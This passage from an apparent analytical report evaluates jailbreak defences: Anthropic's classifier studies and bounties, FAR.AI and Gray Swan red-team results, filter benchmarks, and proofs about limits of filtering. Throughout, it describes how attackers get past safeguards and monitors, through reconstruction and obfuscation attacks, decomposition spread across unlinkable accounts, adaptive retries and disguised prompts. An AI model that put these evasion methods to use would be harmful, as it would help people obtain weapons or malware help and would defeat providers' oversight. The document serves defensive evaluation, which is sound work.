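A language model without safety training then wrote requests that covered the rules, along with harmful and harmless answers to them. The researchers translated and paraphrased these, rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks, and had a model generate further attacks. They also added many harmless conversations to reduce false positives. When the policy changes, the developer can edit the rules and generate new examples without waiting to collect real attacks.

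The researchers used this data to train an input classifier and an output classifier. The output classifier scores the answer after every token, predicting whether the finished answer will be harmful, and stops delivery if the score passes a threshold. The input classifier also learns to block requests for encoded answers, because the output classifier sees only the answer and might not be able to interpret it.

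### Two months of paid attacks

Anthropic invited 405 people through HackerOne to attack a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and about 183 actively took part. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that the participants spent 4,720 hours on it (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), which is why Anthropic usually says "over 3,000 hours". The participants knew how the system was built. Each tried to find a single technique that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for a reward of up to $15,000.

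An automated grader compared each answer with those of a model that had no safety training. An answer counted if it contained at least half as much relevant detail. By this standard, none of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, though nine answered more than six. When the researchers required about as much detail as the unrestricted model gave, no report answered more than five questions, and the most successful participant answered six across all their reports.

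These counts may overstate what the attackers got. Many of the best-scoring reports exploited the grader, for example by giving very long answers that happened to mention enough of the right topics. On the other hand, participants needed only half the detail to earn their reward, so they had little reason to push for more.

In one report, an apparent universal jailbreak came from a fault in the surrounding software, which delivered up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. A test of the classifier alone would have missed this fault.

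Sharma and colleagues also estimated how much the partial answers would help an attacker. In their model, someone has to complete a series of steps, and each step has a 95% chance of success with a fully detailed answer and a 50% chance with a half-detailed one. Based on their most successful participant, they assume that the guarded system gives full detail 60% of the time and half detail otherwise. The chance of completing one step is then:

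0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

An attacker would complete a ten-step project about 60% of the time with the unrestricted model (0.95¹⁰) and about 7% of the time with the guarded one (0.77¹⁰). These figures apply if the steps are independent and a failed step ends the project. A real attacker could ask again, so the guard's benefit may be smaller.

The prototype's main weakness was that it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. A system that refuses that many requests will also stop a lot of attacks, but no provider could run it as a general service.

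### What the input classifier did without the output classifier

Sharma and colleagues then took a random 10% of the prompts from the programme and ran them on four versions of the system.

| System | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Model without safety training | About 16% |
| Model with safety training | About 14% |
| Safety-trained model and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety-trained model and both classifiers | 0.5% |

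Even the model without safety training gave few useful answers, probably because participants had reworded the questions so heavily that the meaning was no longer quite the same. The input classifier stopped about six in seven of the attacks that got past safety training. This is good evidence that a separate check can catch attacks that the model misses.

The comparison has no version with only the output classifier, so it is harder to tell how much the input classifier would add to such a system. If that version had also let through 2% of attacks, adding the input classifier would have stopped only 1.5 more per 100, instead of 12.

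The 2% figure also comes from the prototype, which had a 44% refusal rate. A looser threshold would let more attacks through. The participants wrote their prompts to get past both classifiers. Someone who faced only the input classifier could have put all their effort into getting past it.

### A version that a service could run

For a second round of tests, Anthropic built smaller classifiers, extended the list of permitted content and changed the thresholds. The new rules covered only chemical weapons. Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which shares its title with the paper, gives the results on 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts. The attack success rate for a newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 86% without classifiers and 4.4% with both.

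The 86% is much higher than the 14% in the earlier comparison partly because the researchers chose the prompts differently. They discarded any synthetic prompt that failed to get a harmful answer from a model without safety training, so nearly all the remaining prompts could work. The two sets of results were also graded by different rules.

The synthetic test included kinds of attack that were absent from the classifiers' training data. However, the researchers chose the combination of thresholds that caught the most attacks in their jailbreak dataset, within limits on false positives. The result could therefore be slightly better than it would be on a completely new dataset.

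In a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, the improved system's refusal rate was 0.38 percentage points higher than the unguarded model's. The difference is about 19 conversations, too few to distinguish from chance. The increase was more noticeable for chemistry questions, as expected of a classifier trained on chemical weapons. Improved classifiers trained on the prototype's wider set of subjects had a false positive rate of about 1.74%, still far below the prototype's 44%.

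The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, and nearly all of this came from the input side. In the sample that Sharma and colleagues used for their estimate, the average input was 19,323 tokens long and the average answer only 607. Both classifiers used the same small model, so the cost of each depends mostly on how much it reads:

19,323 / (19,323 + 607) ≈ 97%

Inputs on Claude.ai are long because they include earlier turns and attached documents. A service that answers short, separate questions would spend a much smaller share on its input check.

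The study also found a modest advantage to checking inputs. In 1.17% of the synthetic attacks, the output classifier stopped the answer only after the user would have seen something harmful. An input classifier that recognises such an attack blocks it before the user sees any harmful text.

Input classifiers had more trouble with unfamiliar attacks than with familiar ones, although larger classifiers had less trouble. Output classifiers did better on the unfamiliar attacks. Sharma and colleagues suggest that a new way of altering a request doesn't necessarily produce a new kind of answer, and that some of these attacks made the model write worse answers, which looked more suspicious.

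### The public trial

For a week in February 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to get a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to give detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody succeeded in the first five days, but four participants did after that. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and another had come close.

Anthropic's count of 339 participants, who spent about 3,700 hours on the trial, includes only people who got past at least one question. In all, 13,960 people tried. The four successes amount to 1.2% of the smaller group and 0.03% of the larger one, but neither percentage is a good estimate of a determined attacker's chance of success.

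The test conditions helped the attackers in two ways. They could see from an automated grader when an answer was good enough, which someone trying to make a weapon could learn only by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. On a live service, it could have retrained them and investigated users who kept triggering them.

A developer testing its own product chooses the questions, the grading and what to publish. Anthropic offered large rewards to outsiders and reported that one of them had won, which makes the study more credible than a purely internal test. The study also shows why a claim that no universal jailbreak was found should include the hours of testing and the date.

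### Four flagship models under the same attacks

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) compared models from four companies on behalf of FAR.AI. They collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. Some carry the harmful request, while others disguise it, add a pretext or follow up on the model's first answer. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The researchers tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced red teamer put together.

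The researchers used 360 harmful requests, divided equally among five categories of threat (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber). For half, specialists sought technical requests that would be harmful whatever their stated purpose. The other half were less technical but plainly malicious. To save money, the researchers tried each combination on a few requests first and ran only the promising combinations on the full set.

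An attack counted as universal if it passed FAR.AI's three-quarters threshold in at least one of the five subjects. The costs come from the report and from FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
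| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |

The cost is what an attacker with FAR.AI's tools would spend on average, not a market price. The expert was far more productive than random search, and more than three quarters of the expert's combinations were universal against Grok 4.5. But both did best against the same models in the same subjects, so the expert was mostly exploiting the same weak points more efficiently.

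A newer model was not always safer. Ten of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3, and none were for its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other four subjects, the number for Grok 4.5 was similar or higher.

The zeros for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are impressive, but many attacks could remain undiscovered. If a share *q* of all possible combinations were universal, the chance that 1,000 random ones would include none would be (1 − *q*)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5% when *q* is 0.3%. A random search of this size therefore can't confidently rule out a share of 0.3%, which would be 300,000 of the 100 million combinations.

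The automated grader probably made all the models look somewhat safer than they were. In a check against 600 answers labelled by people, it missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. If it missed 23.6% of every attack's successes, an attack would have to work about 98% of the time to reach the 75% score needed to count as universal. In biology it missed 33%, so even a perfect attack would fall short. The misses can't be spread evenly across attacks, since the grader found ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3, but some attacks may well have scored just below the threshold because of them.

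Timm and colleagues reached every model through its provider's API, the interface that other companies' software uses. They saw only the responses, so their results describe each system as a whole and can't show whether an input check, the model's training or an output check stopped a particular attack on Fable 5. Their recommendation to use separate input and output filters is sensible, but their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of such filters. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, might have done badly because of weaker safety training.

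FAR.AI is independent of the four companies in that it doesn't build competing models, but it tests safeguards for several developers. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) thank FAR.AI, the UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart for attacking versions of Anthropic's newer classifiers. Anthropic may therefore have had more practice against FAR.AI's methods than some competitors. The security company F5 (2026) also placed Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last in its August index, so the ranking is less likely to be specific to FAR.AI.

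All the attacks were static, meaning the researchers fixed each one in advance and did not adjust it after seeing the model's reply. They left out methods that search for a weakness in one particular model because these cost much more to run, though they acknowledge that such methods can be especially effective against the best-defended models. A static test can fairly show whether a provider has dealt with known techniques, but it makes a defence look stronger than it would against an attacker who keeps adjusting.

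At least one of the two models that withstood testing could be broken another way. FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in the week of 13 July. On 3 August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave mentioned a universal jailbreak that had got the same model to help with cyberattacks. They don't say when it was discovered, so it may have been found before or after FAR.AI's test. Either way, trying 1,500 combinations of known techniques didn't reveal it.

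### Newer models, scored by attempt

By December 2026 all four of these models had newer competitors. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, reports the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. Gray Swan runs public red-teaming competitions and uses the attacks participants invent, so its tests include attacks that people have adapted to guarded models.

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
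|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These rates aren't comparable with FAR.AI's counts. A model could let through one attempt in fifty, each on a different request, without having a universal jailbreak. It could also have a reliable universal jailbreak that hardly anybody has found.

By the earlier formula for repeated attempts, an attacker who makes 50 independent tries has about a 51% chance of at least one success if each try has a 1.4% chance of working, and about a 95% chance if each has a 5.7% chance. A single success would matter more for malware, which the table doesn't cover, than for a chemical weapon, which requires a long series of accurate answers.

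Success in the competitions varied widely between participants and between models. Across 26 models, 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages and broke a model's safeguards 157,308 times, or 2.8% of the time. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, succeeded even once. In the challenge that ended on 27 November, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

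Gray Swan presents these as scores for whole models and doesn't break them down by layer. A customer can use them to choose a model, but not to judge whether adding an input check would help.

### Content filters tested at each stage

In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested six filters and recorded separately what each caught at the input and at the output. They applied ten published attack methods to five open models and two of OpenAI's, using 417 harmful requests. They then ran all six filters on the prompts and five on the answers as well, since the sixth reads only prompts.

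The table shows four of the attacks on GPT-4o, with Llama Guard as the filter.

| Type of attack | Succeeded against the model alone | Flagged at the input | Flagged at the output | Flagged at neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn | 43% | 95% | 11% | 4% |
| Decomposition | 36% | 66% | 75% | 17% |
| Model-assisted | 41% | 63% | 21% | 28% |
| Obfuscation as code | 71% | 39% | 85% | 13% |

The last column gives an upper limit on the attack success rate, because it also counts attacks that the model refused or misunderstood. With both checks in place, the multi-turn attack could succeed at most 4% of the time.

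The same reasoning gives limits for the input check alone. It flagged 95% of the multi-turn attacks, so at most 5% could have succeeded, down from 43%. It flagged only 39% of the attacks written as code, which would cut their success rate from 71% to between 32% and 61%, depending on how many of the flagged attacks would have failed anyway. The output check did much better on these attacks, presumably because the answer was easier to read than the request.

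An operator choosing only one check would therefore want the input check for the first type of attack and the output check for the last. The two checks also tended to miss the same decomposition attacks. If they had missed attacks independently, about 9% (0.34 × 0.25) would have got past both, but 17% did.

The multi-turn result may overstate how well the filters work. According to Xin and colleagues, the filters could detect this attack because the conversation as a whole had become harmful by the end. On a live service, they would have to classify the conversation at every turn, including the early ones when nothing looked wrong.

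Some of the published numbers also contradict each other. For one attack on GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's filter reportedly flagged 57% of inputs, which leaves at most 43% that could have passed both stages, yet the reported figure is 50%. The rows above don't have this problem, but the errors are a reason not to rely on small differences.

### How the filters treat harmless prompts

Xin and colleagues paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic. They ran the filters on both sets, without any jailbreak.

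| Filter | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | Seconds per attack sample, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% | 0.028 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 77% | 5% | 0.455 |
| InjecGuard, a prompt injection detector | 47% | 6% | 0.030 |
| GradSafe (reads prompts only) | 97% | 12% | 40.67 |
| o3, an OpenAI reasoning model | 99% | 14% | 7.22 |
| Prompt Guard | 100% | 100% | 0.219 |

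Prompt Guard flagged everything, so its near-perfect record against jailbreaks doesn't show that it can tell them from harmless prompts. Xin and colleagues nevertheless name it as one of the two filters that block most attacks at the input. Their main finding, that at least one filter can detect nearly every attack, would hold for any set of filters that included one that flags everything. Results from o3 still give the finding some support, since it flagged more than 90% of inputs for nearly every attack, but it also flagged one in seven harmless prompts.

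Many of the wrongly flagged prompts mention alarming things for ordinary reasons, such as to ask about the history of a massacre. A 6% rate on such prompts might be a reasonable estimate for a service used mainly by historians or the police, but it doesn't mean that Llama Guard would block 6% of a bank's customers.

Most of the attacks in this test were designed to get past the training of unfiltered models, and some don't disguise the request. Xin and colleagues conclude that earlier studies overestimated how dangerous these attacks are in practice, which seems right. But the test doesn't show that the filters would do as well against people who knew about them.

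Results are hard to compare across studies even when the filter has the same name. Llama Guard let through 70% of attack inputs on average in tests by Zhang and colleagues. It let through between 5% and 62%, depending on the attack, in tests on GPT-4o by Xin and colleagues. Both papers cite the original 2023 version of Llama Guard. Prompt Guard flagged every harmless prompt here, while a later version flagged hardly any plain harmful requests in tests by Islam and colleagues.

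Hong and colleagues tried to remove such differences by using the same settings throughout. They ran 20 attacks on 11 models, with nine defences, 100 harmful requests and three automated judges. But dropping a single method could still reverse which type of attack looked strongest. Judging the same answers with a different description of the behaviour to look for also changed the measured success rate.

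The tests also showed that a defence can turn a safe answer into a harmful one. An input check that only blocks requests can't do this, but a defence that rewrites them might, for example by turning a garbled request into one the model understands. An operator who wants to rewrite suspicious inputs instead of blocking them should test for this first.

### Where the evidence supports an input check

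The evidence for screening inputs is strongest for services that mainly face reused public attacks. A classifier that is cheap to run, such as Llama Guard, catches many of these attacks, and some models would otherwise comply with a large share of them. FAR.AI's results show that even a flagship model may not be hardened against new combinations of public techniques. Providers tend to patch the exact wording of well-known prompts, so an operator should test its input check on new combinations too, not just on prompts copied from a public list.

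Anthropic's studies support using an input check together with an output check for a narrow subject with severe consequences, such as chemical weapons. The developer can write detailed rules for one subject and train the classifiers on thousands of examples. Most users never ask about the subject, so a strict threshold rarely affects them, although it will affect chemists more. The studies provide much less evidence about a classifier that enforces a provider's entire policy, from malware to hate speech.

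A company that reaches a model through an API can use FAR.AI's and Gray Swan's results to choose a provider, but it has to measure for itself how much its own input check helps. It could send the same attacks to its service with the check on and off and compare how many succeed. The check also needs to read everything customers can alter. If they can write the system prompt or supply earlier turns, as an API often allows, they can put an attack there, and some techniques in FAR.AI's collection do this.

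On a service with heavy harmless traffic, the false positive rate matters most. For every million harmless conversations, the prototype's 44% rate would mean 440,000 refusals, a 1.74% rate would mean 17,400, and an increase of 0.38 points would mean 3,800 more. As in the earlier example of a service with few attackers, nearly everyone refused would be a legitimate user. The operator should decide what false positive rate it can accept, set every candidate guardrail to that rate on the service's traffic, and then compare how many attacks each one catches.

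## What a check on inputs alone cannot see

Comparing guardrails at the same false positive rate shows which one classifies inputs best. But in some attacks the input contains nothing a classifier could recognise, because the harm appears only in the answer, or only when someone combines several answers. Each of these limits has a partial remedy, and most of the remedies involve checking something besides the current input.

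### Inputs that make sense only beside the answer

Anthropic's 2025 Constitutional Classifiers checked inputs and outputs separately. When Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic tested that design further, they found two types of attack that got past it. Reconstruction attacks scatter a request through a longer, harmless text and have the model reassemble it. Output obfuscation attacks get the model to write its answer in a code, which sometimes makes sense only to someone who has also read the prompt. Each classifier checks only the prompt or only the answer, and either can look harmless on its own.

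Both types make the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74.2% right on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. It got 49% and 32.3% under two attacks that combined these techniques. Guessing among the four options would have given about 25%. The two attacks lowered accuracy by different amounts, so an attacker might find a version that lowers it even less.

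Cunningham and colleagues replaced both checks with an exchange classifier. It first scores the prompt alone, then scores the prompt and the answer together, a batch of tokens at a time, while the model is still writing. A reconstruction attack often becomes visible at this second stage, because the model starts to reassemble the hidden request in its answer. The exchange classifier needed no special training, since the researchers kept a classifier they had trained for inputs running after the answer began.

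They tested this and two later designs by paying people to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Added computation (older system = 100) | High-risk jailbreaks | Attempts | Live traffic refused |
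|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Four of the 13 jailbreaks of the older system got the model to answer all eight questions, and these four took an average of 27 hours each to find. The exchange classifier had one such jailbreak, which took 100 hours to find.

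These counts are small. At the older system's rate, 226,000 attempts would produce about four high-risk jailbreaks on average, but two or fewer about one time in five by chance. The three newer systems together provide stronger evidence of improvement, with 8 high-risk jailbreaks in about 993,000 attempts, where the older rate predicts 18 or 19. Anthropic also changed the protected model, half of the questions and the rewards between rounds, so the exchange classifier may not account for all of the improvement.

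### How Anthropic made the check cheap

The exchange classifier took 50% more computation than the two separate checks. To reduce this, Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller exchange classifier in front of it, with about a third of the cost, and sent only flagged exchanges to the larger one. About 10% of traffic went on to the larger classifier. If that classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the average cost is:

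1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43 units

The small classifier accounts for about 77% of this, so any further large saving had to come from the first stage. The final system replaces the small classifier with a probe, a simple detector that reads the protected model's activations. For a 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma, a probe on every layer would take about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter model would take about 8 billion.

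Training the probe was less simple. Each exchange in the training data has one label, harmful or harmless, but the probe has to produce a score at every token. Suppose two exchanges open with the same harmless paragraph and only one of them turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the score for that paragraph towards 0.5, because half of the examples containing it have the label "harmful". Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd token can't trigger an alarm, and weight the training error at each token by

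*w*ₜ = exp(*z*ₜ / τ) / Σ exp(*z*ₛ / τ)

Here *z*ₜ is the averaged score at token *t*, the sum runs over all scored tokens, and τ, which they set to 1, controls how much the weights differ. If one token scores −3 and another scores 2, the second gets more than 99% of the weight. The harmless paragraph therefore has almost no influence on training, so the probe can keep scoring it as harmless. In an entirely harmless exchange, the same weighting heavily penalises a confident false alarm.

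The probe sends about 5.5% of exchanges to a classifier, and the system then combines their scores, giving the probe's 55% of the weight. The probe's scores correlated less with an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores did with each other, which fits the earlier evidence that different kinds of layers tend to fail on different inputs. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests at a higher rate.

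Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system. They found one high-risk jailbreak, which took 30 hours to find, and no attack got answers to all eight questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. The system needs about one-fortieth of the computation that the exchange classifier needs by itself, and Anthropic estimates that guarding Claude Opus 4 with it adds roughly 1% more computation.

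The system flagged 0.05% of queries in a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5's live traffic that ended on 1 January 2026. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from the 2025 classifiers' 0.38%. But the 0.38% was an increase in refusals, measured on a sample too small to distinguish it from chance. Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design and found that it refused 0.073% of live traffic, which makes the reduction closer to a third. The two intermediate systems refused slightly less than the final one.

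Cunningham and colleagues did not test an input classifier by itself, so the table doesn't show how much worse one would do. But the older system had both an input and an output classifier, and the attacks still got through. An input-only guardrail makes its only decision before the most useful evidence against these attacks exists. An operator that already has an input classifier may be able to run it on the answer too, though this takes extra computation. A company that rents its model can do this, but it usually can't add a probe.

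An exchange classifier can act too late if it waits for the answer, as any output check can. It begins with the prompt alone, so it can stop a plain request for ransomware before the model writes anything.

### Harmless parts of a harmful task

Checking the answer as well as the input doesn't help if both are harmless. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) describes attackers who ask for the parts of a prohibited result in separate conversations and assemble them afterwards. One example is ransomware, whose individual functions can be benign. No single exchange breaks the provider's policy, so there are no grounds for an input-side guardrail or an exchange classifier to block one.

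An attacker who splits a task into parts has to know which parts to ask for and how they fit together. Anyone can get a model to print the letters of the alphabet, but they would have to know a dangerous recipe already to spell it out with those letters. Decomposition is therefore most useful to someone who understands the overall task but can't do some of the steps. Glukhov and colleagues recommended treating this as a computer security problem, with access controls and user monitoring.

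The simplest form of monitoring keeps a history for each account. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) compared two ways of doing this. Looking at a user's most recent requests worked well when most of them were harmful. Storing up to 30 of the user's most suspicious requests still had some success when harmless requests greatly outnumbered harmful ones.

An attacker with several accounts can avoid building up a suspicious history on any of them. In tests by Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, a standard monitor caught attacks spread across accounts only a fifth as often as earlier kinds of attack. Their alternative compares requests from different accounts as they arrive:

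1. A standard monitor scores the new request for suspiciousness.
2. Software converts the request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups it with the most similar earlier requests.
3. If the request is suspicious enough, or its group has built up enough evidence, a language model reads the related requests together and decides whether to refuse the new one.

Suppose a service blocks any single request that scores 0.8 or higher, and reviews a group of requests when its three highest scores add up to at least 1.5. Three related requests from three accounts, each scoring 0.6, would all pass separately. Together they score 1.8, so the service would review them as a group.

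This monitor caught distributed attacks about 30% earlier than a standard one and added almost no delay to about 99% of traffic. During two months of red teaming, it also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variants of the same attack on different accounts.

The monitor's task was easier in the tests than it would be in a large service. Harmless conversations outnumbered attack conversations by 10 or 100 to one, and the monitor's advantage over a standard one narrowed as the harmless traffic grew. In the earlier example of a service with few attackers, the ratio was about 10,000 to one. Brown and colleagues also counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any one of its harmful requests, even if the attacker had already received several useful answers.

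### Accounts that the provider cannot link

Suppose requests for parts A, B and C of a harmful program arrive from three new accounts. One attacker may control all three, or three programmers may each need one part for ordinary work. If the text, timing and account details are the same in both cases, no analysis of the requests can tell the two cases apart. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that this holds even for a defender with unlimited computing power and perfect knowledge of what each answer makes possible.

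The provider does better if legitimate requests for these parts usually come from established customers, because it can then treat new accounts with more suspicion and still block few legitimate users. According to Sun and colleagues, this works against an attacker who follows a fixed plan and never retries. If the attacker can retry, their chance of success approaches 100% against any defence that keeps its false positive rate at a fixed low level.

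Retries help attackers get past a guardrail. Suppose a task has four parts, and the guardrail blocks 1% of requests for each part because it can't tell attackers from legitimate users. If its decisions are independent, an attacker gets all four parts on the first try 96% of the time (0.99⁴). With one retry for each part, this rises to 99.96%.

Sun and colleagues tested ten defences on 91 tasks and 11,393 legitimate requests for the same functionality. They allowed each defence to block up to 1% of those requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. The limit for unrelated traffic was lenient, at ten times the share of live traffic that Anthropic's system flagged. Every defence either failed to stop the attacks or blocked too many legitimate requests.

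Brown and colleagues got a more encouraging result because their monitor relied on similarities between the parts of a cyberattack. Sun and colleagues removed this advantage by pairing the attackers' requests with legitimate requests for the same functions. Monitoring across accounts should therefore work better when the parts of a harmful task are unusual than when ordinary programmers routinely request them.

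For tasks made of common parts, the provider needs information from outside the requests. Sun and colleagues suggest linking identities reliably, making new accounts costly, or controlling how people use the answers. For example, a provider could ask for proof of identity before giving access to its strongest model. This would make it harder to open many accounts, but it would exclude some legitimate users and require the provider to collect personal information about the rest.

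### Inputs unlike the training data

A fine-tuned guardrail learns from examples, so it can fail on an attack that doesn't resemble them, as Llama Guard did in the AdaptiveGuard tests described earlier.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, found a similar weakness in a small experiment. They ran 1,097 jailbreak prompts from a public benchmark through two 2024 filters, Llama Guard 2 and Google's ShieldGemma. Llama Guard 2 let 34% through and ShieldGemma 79%. When the researchers obfuscated the same prompts, Llama Guard 2 let 66% to 88% through and ShieldGemma 78% to 92%, depending on the form of obfuscation.

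These rates are for the filters alone. A prompt counted as getting through whether or not a model could understand it, so the attack success rate against a complete service could be much lower. Both filters are also old and fairly small. The experiment is stronger evidence that changing a prompt's form can defeat a filter than it is of how often current filters fail.

An operator can block text that the guardrail can't interpret, much as Anthropic's 2025 input classifier blocked requests for encoded answers. This can inconvenience programmers, who use encodings for ordinary reasons. The *Rapid Response* study found that retraining on each new form of attack also helps, but an operator can do this only after someone has noticed the attack.

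Cunningham and colleagues ran a more favourable test on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work they had never used for training. With a probe on every layer, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. The subject was still the same as in training, so the test shows little about how the probe would do on a different kind of threat. The researchers also counted an attack as stopped if the probe flagged it at any point, even if the user would already have seen part of the answer.

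### Attackers who adjust to the defence

In tests by Sun and colleagues, an attacker who learned only from whether the service allowed or blocked each request succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one who used a fixed approach.

Their attacker spread requests over accounts that the provider couldn't link, so the figures don't apply to every guardrail. But almost any service gives away this much information, since users can usually tell when it has refused them. A provider could slow an attacker's adjustments by limiting retries or investigating accounts with many blocked requests, but these measures depend on recognising that the attempts belong together, which unlinkable accounts prevent.

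The length and type of testing also matter. Paid participants in Anthropic's programme found no universal jailbreak for the version with two exchange classifiers, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme found some, with considerable effort and automated tools. A provider relying only on the programme would have thought this version safer than it was.

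A well-funded attacker could easily spend the 30 hours it took to find one high-risk jailbreak in 198,000 attempts, so that low rate is less reassuring than it sounds.

### A proof about filters weaker than the model

Several researchers have tried to prove that no guardrail can be complete. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of their 2026 paper, proves a limit on filters with less computing power than the model they protect. Most input-side guardrails are such filters, because operators keep them small to save time and money.

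The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which locks a message so that locking it is quick but unlocking it takes a long time, however many computers work on it at once. One version relies on the function

*f*(*r*) = *r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*

where *n* is the product of two large prime numbers and "mod *n*" means the remainder after division by *n*. Someone who knows only *n* has to square *r* and take the remainder *t* times in a row, while someone who knows the two primes can take a shortcut.

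An example uses *n* = 7 × 11 = 77, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10, which are far too small for real use. Squaring *r* ten times modulo *n* gives 16. Someone who knows the primes can replace the exponent 2¹⁰ = 1,024 with its remainder after division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. The remainder is 4, and 2⁴ = 16 takes only two squarings.

In the proof, an attacker hides a locked instruction in the random choices used to generate an innocent-looking prompt. The model has enough time to unlock the instruction and follow it. A filter that has to decide much sooner can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

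The result assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers commonly assume but have not proven. It also assumes that the filter runs much faster than the model and can't look inside it. Legitimate prompts must be varied enough that the instruction can be hidden among them, and the filter must let nearly all of them through. Ball and colleagues also construct the protected model specifically to look for locked instructions and follow them, and they acknowledge that its behaviour may seem contrived.

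The theorem therefore proves that no fast filter can protect every possible model, but leaves open whether any particular commercial model has this weakness. In the 2026 version, Ball and colleagues reply that an outside body imposing a filter wouldn't know what was inside the model, so the filter would have to work for every possible model. This argument is good when applied to a regulator that doesn't trust a developer, but weaker when applied to a developer that has trained and tested its own model.

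A provider can also avoid these assumptions by using a more powerful check or one that reads the model's internals. Ball and colleagues conclude that external filters can't guarantee safety without access to those internals. The probe in Anthropic's system has that access, but nobody has proved that it catches every attack.

They prove a similar result for output filters, including filters more powerful than the model. The result applies when determining whether an answer is harmful takes far longer than the filter can run. This might be true of a complex business plan that turns out to discriminate against some customers, but the result is less relevant to a plainly written program that encrypts a victim's files.

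### Does every guardrail have a prompt that defeats it?

Apostol Vassilev, who also led NIST's taxonomy of attacks, argues for a broader limit. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that a finite set of mathematical rules can't prove every true mathematical statement. Vassilev (2026), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapts a later version of this result to guardrails. For any checker *C*, he proves that there is a true statement *T* about prohibited prompts such that

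*C*(*T*, *p*) ≠ 1 for every proof *p*

The checker can never confirm *T*, whatever proof anyone gives it. The statement in Vassilev's proof is "every program that outputs the prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits", where *x* is a prohibited prompt.

Suppose a checker could confirm, for some prohibited prompt, that no program shorter than a million bits can print it. A program could then try every prohibited prompt and every possible proof, and print the first prompt for which the checker confirmed the statement. Writing the number one million takes only 20 bits. If the rest of the program took 10,000 bits, the whole program would be far shorter than a million bits, yet it would print a prompt that the checker had confirmed no program that short can print. The checker therefore can't confirm the statement for any prohibited prompt, although it is true of infinitely many.

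Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy doesn't follow directly from the theorem. The checker can't confirm the length of the shortest program that prints the prompt, but a guardrail doesn't need that length to block the prompt. For example, a guardrail that blocks everything is also a finite rule, and no prompt gets past it.

The conclusion is more convincing for guardrails that also have to let legitimate requests through. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves a related result, that no guardrail can block every dangerous program an AI agent might run without also blocking some safe ones. Glukhov and colleagues had made a similar argument from Rice's theorem, under which no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program has a given kind of behaviour. They point out that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real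 computers, which have limited memory, but checking what programs do is still difficult in practice.

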